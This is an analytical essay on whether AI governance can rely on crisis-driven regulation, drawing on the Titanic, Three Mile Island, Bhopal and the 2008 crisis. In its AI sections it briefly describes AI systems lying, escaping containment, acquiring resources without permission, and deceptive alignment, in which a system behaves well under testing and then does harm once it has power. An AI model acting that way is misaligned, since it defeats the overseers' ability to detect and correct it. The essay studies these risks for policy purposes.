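# Crisis-driven regulation and its dependence on disasters that can be survived

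## What crisis-driven regulation is and what it takes for granted

In September and October 1937 more than 100 people in the United States, many of them children with sore throats, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical without testing the mixture for toxicity. In June 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that required manufacturers to prove a new drug safe before selling it. Some people who expect societies to cope with artificial intelligence (AI) count on the same process, in which a disaster leads to regulation. In 1938 that process relied on doctors, chemists, inspectors and legislators to carry it out, and it would not work if the first serious AI failure left nobody able to write the rule.

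Crisis-driven regulation means rules or institutions that governments create mainly because a disaster or scandal has revealed a danger. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, the historian Edward Balleisen (2014) gives examples from its long history: mining accidents led to workplace safety rules, cholera epidemics to public health regimes, and London's "killer fogs" to pollution controls. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents". Lupo explains that the weak points of complex technologies are hard to see, and sometimes also hidden by trade secrets, so often only an accident exposes them.

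The pattern has exceptions in both directions. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) repeat an older complaint that scholars assume the link between crisis and regulation but rarely examine it. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change, while the Acid Rain Program of 1990 was created without a preceding crisis. The 1938 drug law is a mixed case. According to *Part II*, a chapter in the US Food and Drug Administration's official history, the bill had been stalled in Congress for five years before the poisonings. The law still counts as crisis-driven because the deaths got the bill passed and reshaped its drug provisions.

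### Terms for events and for responses

Political scientists call the kind of disaster that starts this process a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely known event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland narrowed its definition in 1997. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, Birkland's definition requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare, to do harm or reveal possible future harm, to concentrate that harm on a place or a community, and to become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will hold attention. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 did not meet the definition, since the pandemic was neither sudden nor confined to one area, and experts had expected something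 like it.

Birkland's wording allows for events that frighten people without hurting them. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Writers on AI classify near misses differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts them among "AI hazards" and reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. Lupo counts a case in which an AI system nearly caused harm as an incident, so two correct counts of AI incidents can differ.

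A warning shot is a recoverable AI failure that reveals a greater danger of the same kind. The term covers events that differ widely in severity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), researchers typically catch a fairly weak AI system lying, breaking out of a contained environment or getting resources without permission, possibly in a test meant to provoke that behavior. Nobody has to be hurt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build advanced AI, uses the term for a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". Both uses imply that something worse lies ahead. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian and the investigation finds only a worn brake, the failure is recoverable but isn't a warning shot, because it reveals no greater danger.

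Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover from it, and it includes preparations made beforehand. UNDRR, the United Nations disaster-reduction office, gives a similarly broad definition in its glossary entry *Resilience*, from resisting a hazard to recovering from its effects. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, treat it as a strategy for after harm has occurred, though they add that it often needs planning in advance. Their examples include stockpiles, redundant systems, product recalls and kill switches. In *Searching for Safety*, a well-known case for relying on resilience, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky accepts that societies should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but holds that learning from error how to bounce back is usually the better strategy.

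Precaution means restricting an activity because people expect it to cause harm, though nobody has yet shown that it does. The best-known version, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". Marchant and Stevens object that the principle usually leaves out the harm of going without a technology. They grant in passing that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible.

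Crisis-driven regulation can draw on both resilience and precaution. Resilience helps keep a society able to respond to a disaster, and the rule it then adopts may be precautionary. For example, after one drug had killed people, the 1938 law required the maker of every later drug to show that it was safe before selling it.

### The learning sequence

Five steps lead from a harm to protection against its recurrence:

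1. The responders survive.
2. Someone notices the harm and attributes it to its source.
3. Investigators diagnose the cause.
4. The authorities adopt a rule.
5. The rule works before a worse failure comes.

For regulation to follow a disaster, people have to survive it, and so do laboratories, records, a press, and officials with the power to act. The elixir killed people in 15 states but left the rest intact. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search, and state and local health officials helped. They recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons made and distributed. It helped that the poison was in bottles, which could be found and collected. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that humanity would similarly have to survive an AI emergency and then change how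 it governs AI, with robust solutions instead of "shallow, local patches".

Noticing a disaster depends on a pattern and on someone in a position to see it. On 11 October 1937, physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that several patients had died after taking an unfamiliar sulfanilamide compound. The victims had similar symptoms, all typical of kidney failure, and the label named the manufacturer. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, one condition for an event to bring action on AI is that people perceive AI as the cause, even if it was not. Perception may be enough for a political reaction, but it is not enough for learning, because a society that blames the wrong source will regulate the wrong thing.

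Diagnosis was quick in 1937. The association asked for samples, and its laboratory isolated diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Medical journals had already reported that it was toxic, and a few simple animal tests would have shown the same. The remedy was therefore clear from the cause: test before selling. Diagnosis requires evidence that survives the accident, people who can interpret it, and a technology that can be analyzed. Whether AI meets the last requirement is disputed. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI labs respond to unexpected behavior by retraining the system until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

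A new rule then needs political support and, preferably, an existing draft. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, had been pressing for a stronger law and used the deaths to show why it was needed. His agency could seize the medicine only for misbranding, since "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. Ballentine writes that if the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to ensure its recovery. A bill was already in Congress, which also mattered. DeLeo and colleagues describe the opportunity for policy change as short, lasting roughly as long as the public and the media are watching the disaster and the recovery. Balleisen finds that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to assess and policies are hard to draft. Doing some of this work before a disaster is one way to make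 the change while the opportunity lasts.

A law passed after a disaster may not protect anyone. DeLeo and colleagues warn against taking such laws as evidence of learning, because many just send more money to existing programs. But Ballentine credits the 1938 law's section on new drugs with saving the country, 25 years later, from a thalidomide disaster like those in Germany and England. A rule works only if it addresses the real cause, someone enforces it, and there is enough time before anything worse happens. How much time is enough depends on how fast the danger grows, which legislators do not control.

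The sequence protects people only if every step succeeds. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had a 90 percent chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A society that misreads a disaster, or debates it and passes nothing, can try again after the next one, and societies often do. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that new policy tends to follow accumulated experience rather than a single event. Lupo gives the example of international language requirements for pilots and air traffic controllers, which grew out of an analysis of seven incidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed 1,460 people. But responders can try again only if they survive, so when a rule takes several disasters to produce, they have to survive all of them.

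### Size, legibility and recoverability

Three properties of a disaster are easy to confuse: how much harm it does, whether anyone can understand it, and whether anyone remains to act. A failure is recoverable if the affected society can still investigate, repair and change its rules afterward, however many people it harmed. It is unrecoverable if it kills, disempowers or disables the people who would have had to correct it. A failure is legible if people notice it, trace it to its source, explain it well enough to fix it, and widely agree that it happened.

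A disaster can be very large and still recoverable, in the sense that the society can still correct itself afterward, even if the damage is permanent. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 killed 20,000 people in Japan and caused reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant, forcing tens of thousands to leave their homes. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book on crises and regulation, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) write that after such events, agencies, legislative committees, scholars, citizens' groups and often official commissions typically look for causes and argue over new rules. Japan was still able to do all of this after the 2011 disaster.

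A disaster can also be small and hard to recognize. During the elixir search, a doctor in South Carolina told an FDA inspector that he had given the medicine to five people and that none had died. The inspector asked around town, heard about a dead lumber mill worker, and found the man's sister. She led him to a grave in the fields where the family had followed local custom and left the things from the sickroom, including a bottle with an ounce of elixir in it and the doctor's prescription label. Four of the doctor's patients had died. If the inspector had been less persistent, those deaths might have been mistaken for ordinary illness, and nobody would have learned anything from them, even though every institution in the country was working.

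A clear example of an unrecoverable failure has to be hypothetical. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes an engineered virus with a significant chance of killing nearly everyone on Earth if it escapes from storage. Bridges need not withstand a nuclear attack, but the building that holds this virus should, because there is so little room for the "error" in trial and error. A leak with a cause as simple as a cracked seal could leave no one to write a standard for seals. An AI failure could also be unrecoverable without mass death, if the people who would have corrected the system lost the power to do so.

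Official severity scales do not separate recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources. A country in that position may still recover with outside help, so the OECD's top category can include both kinds. Irreversible damage does not distinguish them either, because a society can permanently lose a power station and still hold an inquiry. The OECD already includes irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure in its definition of a serious AI incident, one level below a disaster.

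### The argument under examination

Adaptive optimism is the view that societies will adjust to AI through ordinary institutions, correcting problems as they appear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among its best-known defenders. The argument against relying on it runs as follows:

1. Many past safety regimes followed disasters.
2. Those disasters were recoverable and legible.
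3. Adaptive optimism expects societies to come to govern AI in the same way.
4. Nothing guarantees that AI's first serious failures will be recoverable and legible.
5. Therefore adaptive optimism rests on an unproved premise, namely that they will be.

The claims about past regimes and past disasters can be checked against the historical record, but that record is selective. A disaster that nobody noticed, or that left no one to investigate it, would not have produced a safety regime. The disasters that led to rules are therefore recoverable and legible almost by definition, and we cannot use a list of them to estimate how common the other kinds are.

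The claim about adaptive optimism concerns what people believe, and the evidence for it is what they have written. The claim would fail if the optimists expect most of the protection to come from near misses or from measures taken before any disaster, because they would then depend much less, or not at all, on the process that produced the 1938 law.

The claim that nothing guarantees recoverable and legible failures is a weak forecast. It means only that the first failure could be unrecoverable or illegible, so the conclusion is weak too. The premise that failures will be recoverable and legible could be unproved and still very probable. An optimist could accept the whole argument and reply that nobody demands a guarantee before crossing a road. Whether that reply is good enough depends on how likely an unrecoverable failure is and how much risk of one a society should accept.

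## How four disasters became safety rules

The elixir deaths had a single cause that a laboratory could isolate, and Congress changed the law within nine months. Four larger disasters also led to new rules: the sinking of the Titanic in 1912, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the financial crisis of 2008. But investigators got some of the facts wrong or never agreed on them, and after 2008 Congress legislated before its own inquiry had reported.

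### The Titanic, 1912

The Titanic hit an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning. According to the British Government's *Loss of the Steamship 'Titanic'* (1912), 1,490 of the 2,201 people on board died; other counts are slightly above 1,500. The survivors included officers, lookouts and J. Bruce Ismay, the chairman of the White Star Line, which owned the ship. On 17 April, the day before the rescue ship brought them to New York, the United States Senate ordered an inquiry. Ismay told the senators that the ship had undergone only six or seven hours of trials, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight: Titanic* (2023). In London, a court under Lord Mersey examined 97 witnesses and reported on 30 July.

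Lord Mersey's inquiry found that excessive speed had caused the Titanic's collision. He could not examine the wreck, which lay more than two miles down. When explorers found it in 1985, they saw that the hull had broken in two, which his court had denied. That mistake did not affect the main remedy, which was to require lifeboat space for everyone on board. The Titanic's lifeboats had room for 1,178 people, so more than 1,000 of those on board would have had no seat even if every boat had left full.

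Much of the new law concerned radio. The Californian, just north of the Titanic, had one radio operator, and he had just gone to sleep when the distress call went out. On 23 July, 99 days after the sinking, Congress required ships carrying 50 or more people to have two operators, with one always on duty. The Radio Act, formally *An Act to Regulate Radio Communication* (1912), followed on 13 August and introduced licenses for radio stations. It came quickly partly because the United States Senate had already passed the bill by the time the inquiry recommended it.

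The US Navy reacted even faster. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol History*, it sent cruisers to patrol the Grand Banks of Newfoundland right after the sinking, and two cutters took over in 1913. The first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which governments signed on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the sinking, made the patrol official and required a lifeboat place for everyone on board.

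The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, gives 1 July 1915 as the date the convention took effect. But the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, says in *History of life-saving appliances requirements* that the First World War prevented it from coming into force at all. Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries did adopt much of it in their own regulations, according to Ships and Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. A replacement took effect in 1933, 21 years after the Titanic sank.

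In an earlier accident, in January 1909, the liner Republic collided with another ship in fog near Nantucket. Six people died, and a radio call helped save more than 1,500, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Maritime Radio Distress Call Saves 1,500 Lives*. Congress responded with *An Act to Require Apparatus and Operators for Radio Communication* (1910), which required a radio and one skilled operator. *The Collision, the rescue, and its aftermath* reports that the Republic's operator, Jack Binns, had recommended that someone listen at all times, but nobody acted on his advice. A ship with one operator could therefore still miss a distress call while he slept.

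Britain's lifeboat rule was years out of date when the Titanic sank in 1912. The Board of Trade, the department responsible for shipping, set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage and had last revised its table in 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer measured 12,952 tons. The table's top category was "10,000 and upwards", so the law required the 46,328-ton Titanic to carry boats and rafts for only 962 people. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the board's nautical adviser until 1911, told Lord Mersey's inquiry into the sinking that he had thought it wrong to impose rules "as long as the record was a clean one".

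After questions in Parliament, the board asked an advisory committee to extend the table, and the committee reported in July 1911. The board's reply is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, though Mersey was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days earlier. The committee's version would not have helped, because it required fewer boats on ships with watertight compartments and a radio. The Titanic would have needed 830 boat places under it, fewer than it had.

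### Three Mile Island, 1979

Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened as it was meant to, then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the cooling system was filling up and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. This left much of the core uncovered, and part of it melted.

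The accident killed nobody at the time. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) gave an example projection of 0.7 later cancer deaths, on average, among the two million people living within 50 miles. If such deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, there was about a 50 percent chance of no deaths and a 35 percent chance of one. About 325,000 of those people would eventually die of cancer anyway, so nobody could detect any extra deaths. The commission judged the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired, but the reactor never ran again.

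President Jimmy Carter appointed the 12 commissioners two weeks after the accident. Their staff took more than 150 formal depositions. They were also lucky that the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had never removed a data recorder it installed for the plant's start-up. Regulators did not require one, and the computer printer that logged the plant's alarms ran more than two hours behind and at one point jammed, losing information.

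Nobody could yet look inside the core. A study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that between zero and a few tons of fuel might have liquefied by one suspected process; years later, engineers found that about half of the core had melted. The Kemeny Commission could still see why the operators had gone wrong. Their training had not prepared them for a serious accident, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes. Other inquiries had blamed operator error. The commission accepted that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but concluded that, with so many deficiencies, something like it was "eventually inevitable".

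The commission reported on 30 October, seven months after the accident. It recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade association. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate plants against such standards. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes sweeping changes in operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment to suit its operators. The NRC issued its new rule on emergency planning in August 1980, 17 months after the accident.

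The government did not take all of the advice. The commissioners wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five heads, but the agency still has five. They also warned that technical fixes would achieve little if the same organizations carried them out with the same attitudes. The United States has not had a worse accident at a commercial reactor since. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the top of the reactor vessel.

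An incident at Davis-Besse had also given warning of the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that the same mistake in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, also recognized the problem. None of their warnings reached the utilities before the accident.

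### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984 a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, overheated at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. An alarm went off at 12:50 a.m. but sounded only briefly outside the plant. Nearly 30 tonnes of gas escaped within an hour, according to Chemistry World's *Forty years on from the Bhopal disaster what lessons have been learnt?*

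Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The archived encyclopedia entry *Bhopal disaster* gives an official immediate toll of 2,259, a later state government figure of 3,787, and claims of more than 16,000. The official toll is now 5,295, according to SHP's *Bhopal: were lessons learned from the world's worst industrial disaster?* The counts differ partly because many victims died of their injuries much later. More than 550,000 others were injured.

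Union Carbide, Indian government scientists and India's federal police investigated separately. No one disputes that water or some other contaminant got into the tank and set off a runaway reaction, but there is disagreement about how it got there. Critics blame poor maintenance at the plant, while Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee, which former workers deny. Chemistry World calls the aftermath "a primer on how not to deal with any accident", with failures in patient care, compensation and the openness of the investigation.

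India's first law after the Bhopal leak came in March 1985, less than four months later, and gave the central government the sole right to pursue the victims' compensation claims. The Environment (Protection) Act followed in May 1986, nearly 18 months after the leak, and empowered the government to set standards and close plants. In October 1986, 22 months after the leak, the United States adopted the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they keep, and local committees to plan for accidental releases.

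The argument for a right-to-know law did not depend on whether sabotage started the reaction, because either way the people living around the plant did not know what the gas was or how to protect themselves. *Beyond Belief*, published by a group that campaigns for the survivors, claims that simple instructions could have saved thousands of lives. The group has an interest in the case against Union Carbide, but the American law rests on the same reasoning.

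Congress also had a domestic example. In August 1985 a chemical leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent about 135 people to the hospital. The plant made methyl isocyanate, as the Bhopal plant had. Balleisen lists the "proximity" of a crisis, which includes technological similarity as well as distance, among the factors that determine whether reform is significant or cosmetic. The West Virginia leak would probably have attracted much less attention if Bhopal had not come first.

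Smaller leaks before Bhopal had no such effect. In December 1981 phosgene, another poisonous gas, killed a worker at the plant. In 1982 inspectors sent by Union Carbide listed 61 hazards, 30 of them critical and 11 in the methyl isocyanate units. Their warnings of leaking storage tanks, runaway reactions and failing safety valves closely matched what happened two years later. The company did not publish the audit. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, found it and published several stories on the plant's safety between 1982 and 1984, but the public and the authorities ignored them, according to SHP.

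India has had more fatal leaks since Bhopal, though none on that scale. One at a plastics plant in Visakhapatnam in 2020 killed at least 11 people.

### The financial crisis, 2008

A financial crisis has no single moment of impact. Mortgage lenders and funds had been collapsing for more than a year when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, though that is a convenient date to count from. The harm is also of a different kind. By January 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure and households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009. The commission's staff interviewed more than 700 witnesses, and it held 19 days of public hearings, as HousingWire reported in *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*.

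The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Falling house prices set it off, but the damage spread because banks had borrowed so much. By one measure, the five largest investment banks held as little as $1 of their own capital for every $40 of assets, so a 2.5 percent fall in the value of those assets was enough to wipe out a bank. The banks had to renew much of their borrowing every night, and neither lenders nor regulators could see who was exposed to whom. A month before Lehman's collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures arose from the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The majority also found that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it.

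Four of the ten commissioners disagreed. The argument in one dissent, according to Courthouse News, was that weak American regulation could not explain the crisis because Europe had a credit bubble as well. Peter Wallison, who dissented alone, objected that Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act without trying to understand the causes. He exaggerated, since Congress had held many hearings of its own, but President Barack Obama did sign the law on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed and six months before the commission reported. Among other things, the law created a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system.

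International bodies moved at different speeds. In April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman's failure, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators. Basel III, an international agreement requiring banks to hold more capital, followed in December 2010, 27 months after the failure, and countries phased it in over many years. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 partly tested the new rules. Congress had loosened supervision of banks its size in 2018. Regulators had to guarantee all of the bank's deposits, but no general collapse followed.

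In 1998, ten years before Lehman collapsed, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost more than 90 percent of its capital. The Federal Reserve feared that a rapid sale of the fund's positions would threaten markets around the world, so it arranged for private firms to put in new money. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, urged regulators to pay more attention to systemic risk, the danger that one failure will bring down the whole system. Fourteen months later Congress passed a law that left most privately traded derivatives unregulated. Governments set up a Financial Stability Forum in response to the financial turmoil of the late 1990s, but it was weak enough that they replaced it with the Financial Stability Board in 2009.

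### The four cases compared

The months in the table run from the sinking, the accident, the leak and Lehman's failure.

| Disaster and toll | Investigators and cause | Rules and bodies (months) | What had to survive | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912: 1,490 dead by the British count, slightly over 1,500 by others | US Senate and a British court: excessive speed near ice, with too few lifeboats | Navy ice patrol (at once); two radio operators (3); Radio Act (4); SOLAS signed (21) | Passengers and crew as witnesses, Board of Trade files, two working governments; not the wreck | Republic collision, 1909; lifeboat table unchanged since 1894 |
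| Three Mile Island, 1979: no detectable health effects from radiation | Kemeny Commission and others: stuck valve, then errors by badly prepared operators | INPO (9); emergency planning rule (17) | Operators, a data recorder, company memos, the regulator | Davis-Besse, 1977 |
| Bhopal, 1984: official counts from 2,259 to 5,295 dead, claims above 16,000 | Union Carbide, Indian scientists and police: runaway reaction, origin disputed | Indian compensation law (4); Indian environment act (18); US right-to-know law (22) | Plant workers, the tank, the 1982 audit, Indian courts and ministries, an unharmed US Congress | Fatal leak, 1981; safety audit, 1982 |
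| Financial crisis, 2008: about four million US families lost their homes | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, divided: heavy borrowing, hidden exposures, weak supervision | Financial Stability Board (7); Dodd-Frank (22); Basel III (27) | Bank records, central banks, courts, governments still able to borrow | LTCM rescue, 1998 |

The physical evidence was incomplete after the Titanic and Three Mile Island, and the explanations for Bhopal and the 2008 financial crisis are still disputed. Legislators worked around gaps such as a missing wreck or an unexplained contaminant, which they could do only because the state was intact each time. The financial crisis came closest to threatening the responders themselves, because governments had to commit trillions of dollars to prevent a collapse while their tax revenues were falling.

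Legislators could work around the gaps partly because some of the rules did not depend on the exact cause. Lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship, and an evacuation plan is useful whatever starts the leak. Such rules add resilience and require less knowledge of the cause than rules meant to prevent the accident. But they only work if the harm develops slowly enough for people to respond. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, long enough to launch nearly all of its boats. At Bhopal, most of the gas escaped within an hour, so an evacuation plan would have had to work almost immediately.

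The major laws and agreements took between three months and a little over two years, which was quick enough because the dangers were changing slowly. Utilities needed years to build a reactor, and no shipyard was close to launching a liner ten times the size of the Titanic. But a rule that nobody revises can become inadequate even when growth is slow, as the lifeboat table did while the largest ships grew to about three and a half times their former size over 18 years.

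### What the earlier warnings achieved

Each of these disasters had a smaller predecessor that left plenty of people alive and able to act. Each predecessor failed to prevent the larger disaster for a different reason. After the Republic collision, Congress adopted a rule that was too narrow. After Davis-Besse, the engineers understood the problem, but nobody passed their conclusion on. Union Carbide kept the Bhopal audit to itself. After LTCM, the auditors published their advice, but Congress soon did the opposite.

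A good outcome also made the danger look smaller than it was. Chalmers treated the clean record of Atlantic shipping as a reason to keep the rules unchanged. The Kemeny Commission described the same habit in the nuclear industry, where years without harm to the public had turned a belief in safety into a conviction. A rescue can have a similar effect. Nearly everyone aboard the two ships in the Republic collision survived, and LTCM's creditors avoided a collapse, so people could take both events as proof that existing arrangements worked.

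Small, recoverable failures were therefore often not enough to bring about safety rules. This is a problem for anyone who expects AI incidents to lead to regulation, because a failure may have to do a lot of harm before governments act, and it must still leave them able to act. Near misses and minor accidents are the safest events to learn from, but in these cases people learned too little from them.

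The four cases show that institutions can miss a clear warning from a small failure, but not how often they do, because looking backward from a disaster turns up only the warnings that failed to prevent it. If Babcock & Wilcox had sent out clear instructions in 1978, the accident at Three Mile Island might not have happened, and few people would now have heard of Davis-Besse.

These four successes also cannot show that disasters usually bring reform, or that reform needs a disaster, since they are well known partly because reform followed. To test those claims, researchers would also have to count the disasters that legislators ignored and the rules they adopted without one. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own research, because they chose crises that had typically been followed by some regulatory change in order to study how that change happened. A new rule is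 not necessarily a good one, either. The responses described in *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to the reorganization of whole agencies.

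## Who expects early AI failures to bring the rules, and what they assume

People learned too little from smaller accidents to prevent the Titanic, Three Mile Island and Bhopal disasters. Many people still expect societies to learn how to govern AI from its early failures. Some are optimists who think ordinary institutions will cope. Others think AI could kill everyone, and see a limited disaster as the event most likely to make governments act.

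Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for adaptive optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with other "normal" technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it. They offer this partly as a prediction, which they call the median outcome, and partly as advice on how to treat AI. So when they write that bad systems will fail early and in small ways, it is not always clear whether they expect this to happen anyway or only if people take the advice.

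### Failing early in small uses

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It gains control of the world's resources, including those people need to survive, and turns them all into paperclips. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system so much power. It would first have to work reliably in less critical jobs, and a system that took its orders too literally would fail there. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is "not a lucky accident" but a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology.

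Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much companies could expand each round of road testing. The companies with worse safety practices also did badly in the market. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo after losing its license. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause both failures.

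Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a case of crisis-driven regulation, the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this shows that governments can regulate dangerous new uses of AI as they arise. They also list older industries, including mining, steamboats and garment-making, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. They do not discuss what prompted that regulation. In New York's garment industry, it was the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, which killed 146 people.

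Another of their examples is less reassuring. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals, where the stakes were higher, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use to a doctor who has not yet made the diagnosis. Hospitals could recover because their doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the tool.

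A deceptive system would be harder to catch because it would behave well during tests and early use, then do harm once it had enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. If that fails, defenses outside the system remain, such as financial controls, secure infrastructure and human oversight.

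Later in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor qualified their confidence in testing. They signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, whose *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both sides agreed that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, meaning they will not behave as people intend, and that evaluations will often miss this. They concluded that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe.

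If evaluations often miss the problem, a bad system can get through the early stages, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that bad systems fail early. Safety then depends on people continuing to withhold power from systems that seem to work well. That is sensible advice, but people may not follow it.

### How fast people adopt AI

Learning in stages takes time, so the argument depends on AI spreading slowly. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarizes Narayanan's reasons for expecting this. Developers of something like a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent need to see it fail under real conditions. They have to wait for those failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. In this argument, failures therefore teach developers what to fix and also slow the technology down.

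Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to AI and relying on it. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of total working hours. They admitted that if adoption became very rapid, regulators might not be able to intervene until too late. They had seen no such case in high-stakes work, and they proposed to keep watching the rate of adoption.

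The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks AI adoption is already fast. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this use bypassed the institutions that were supposed to test AI first.

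Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that such numbers show little about what people use AI for. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

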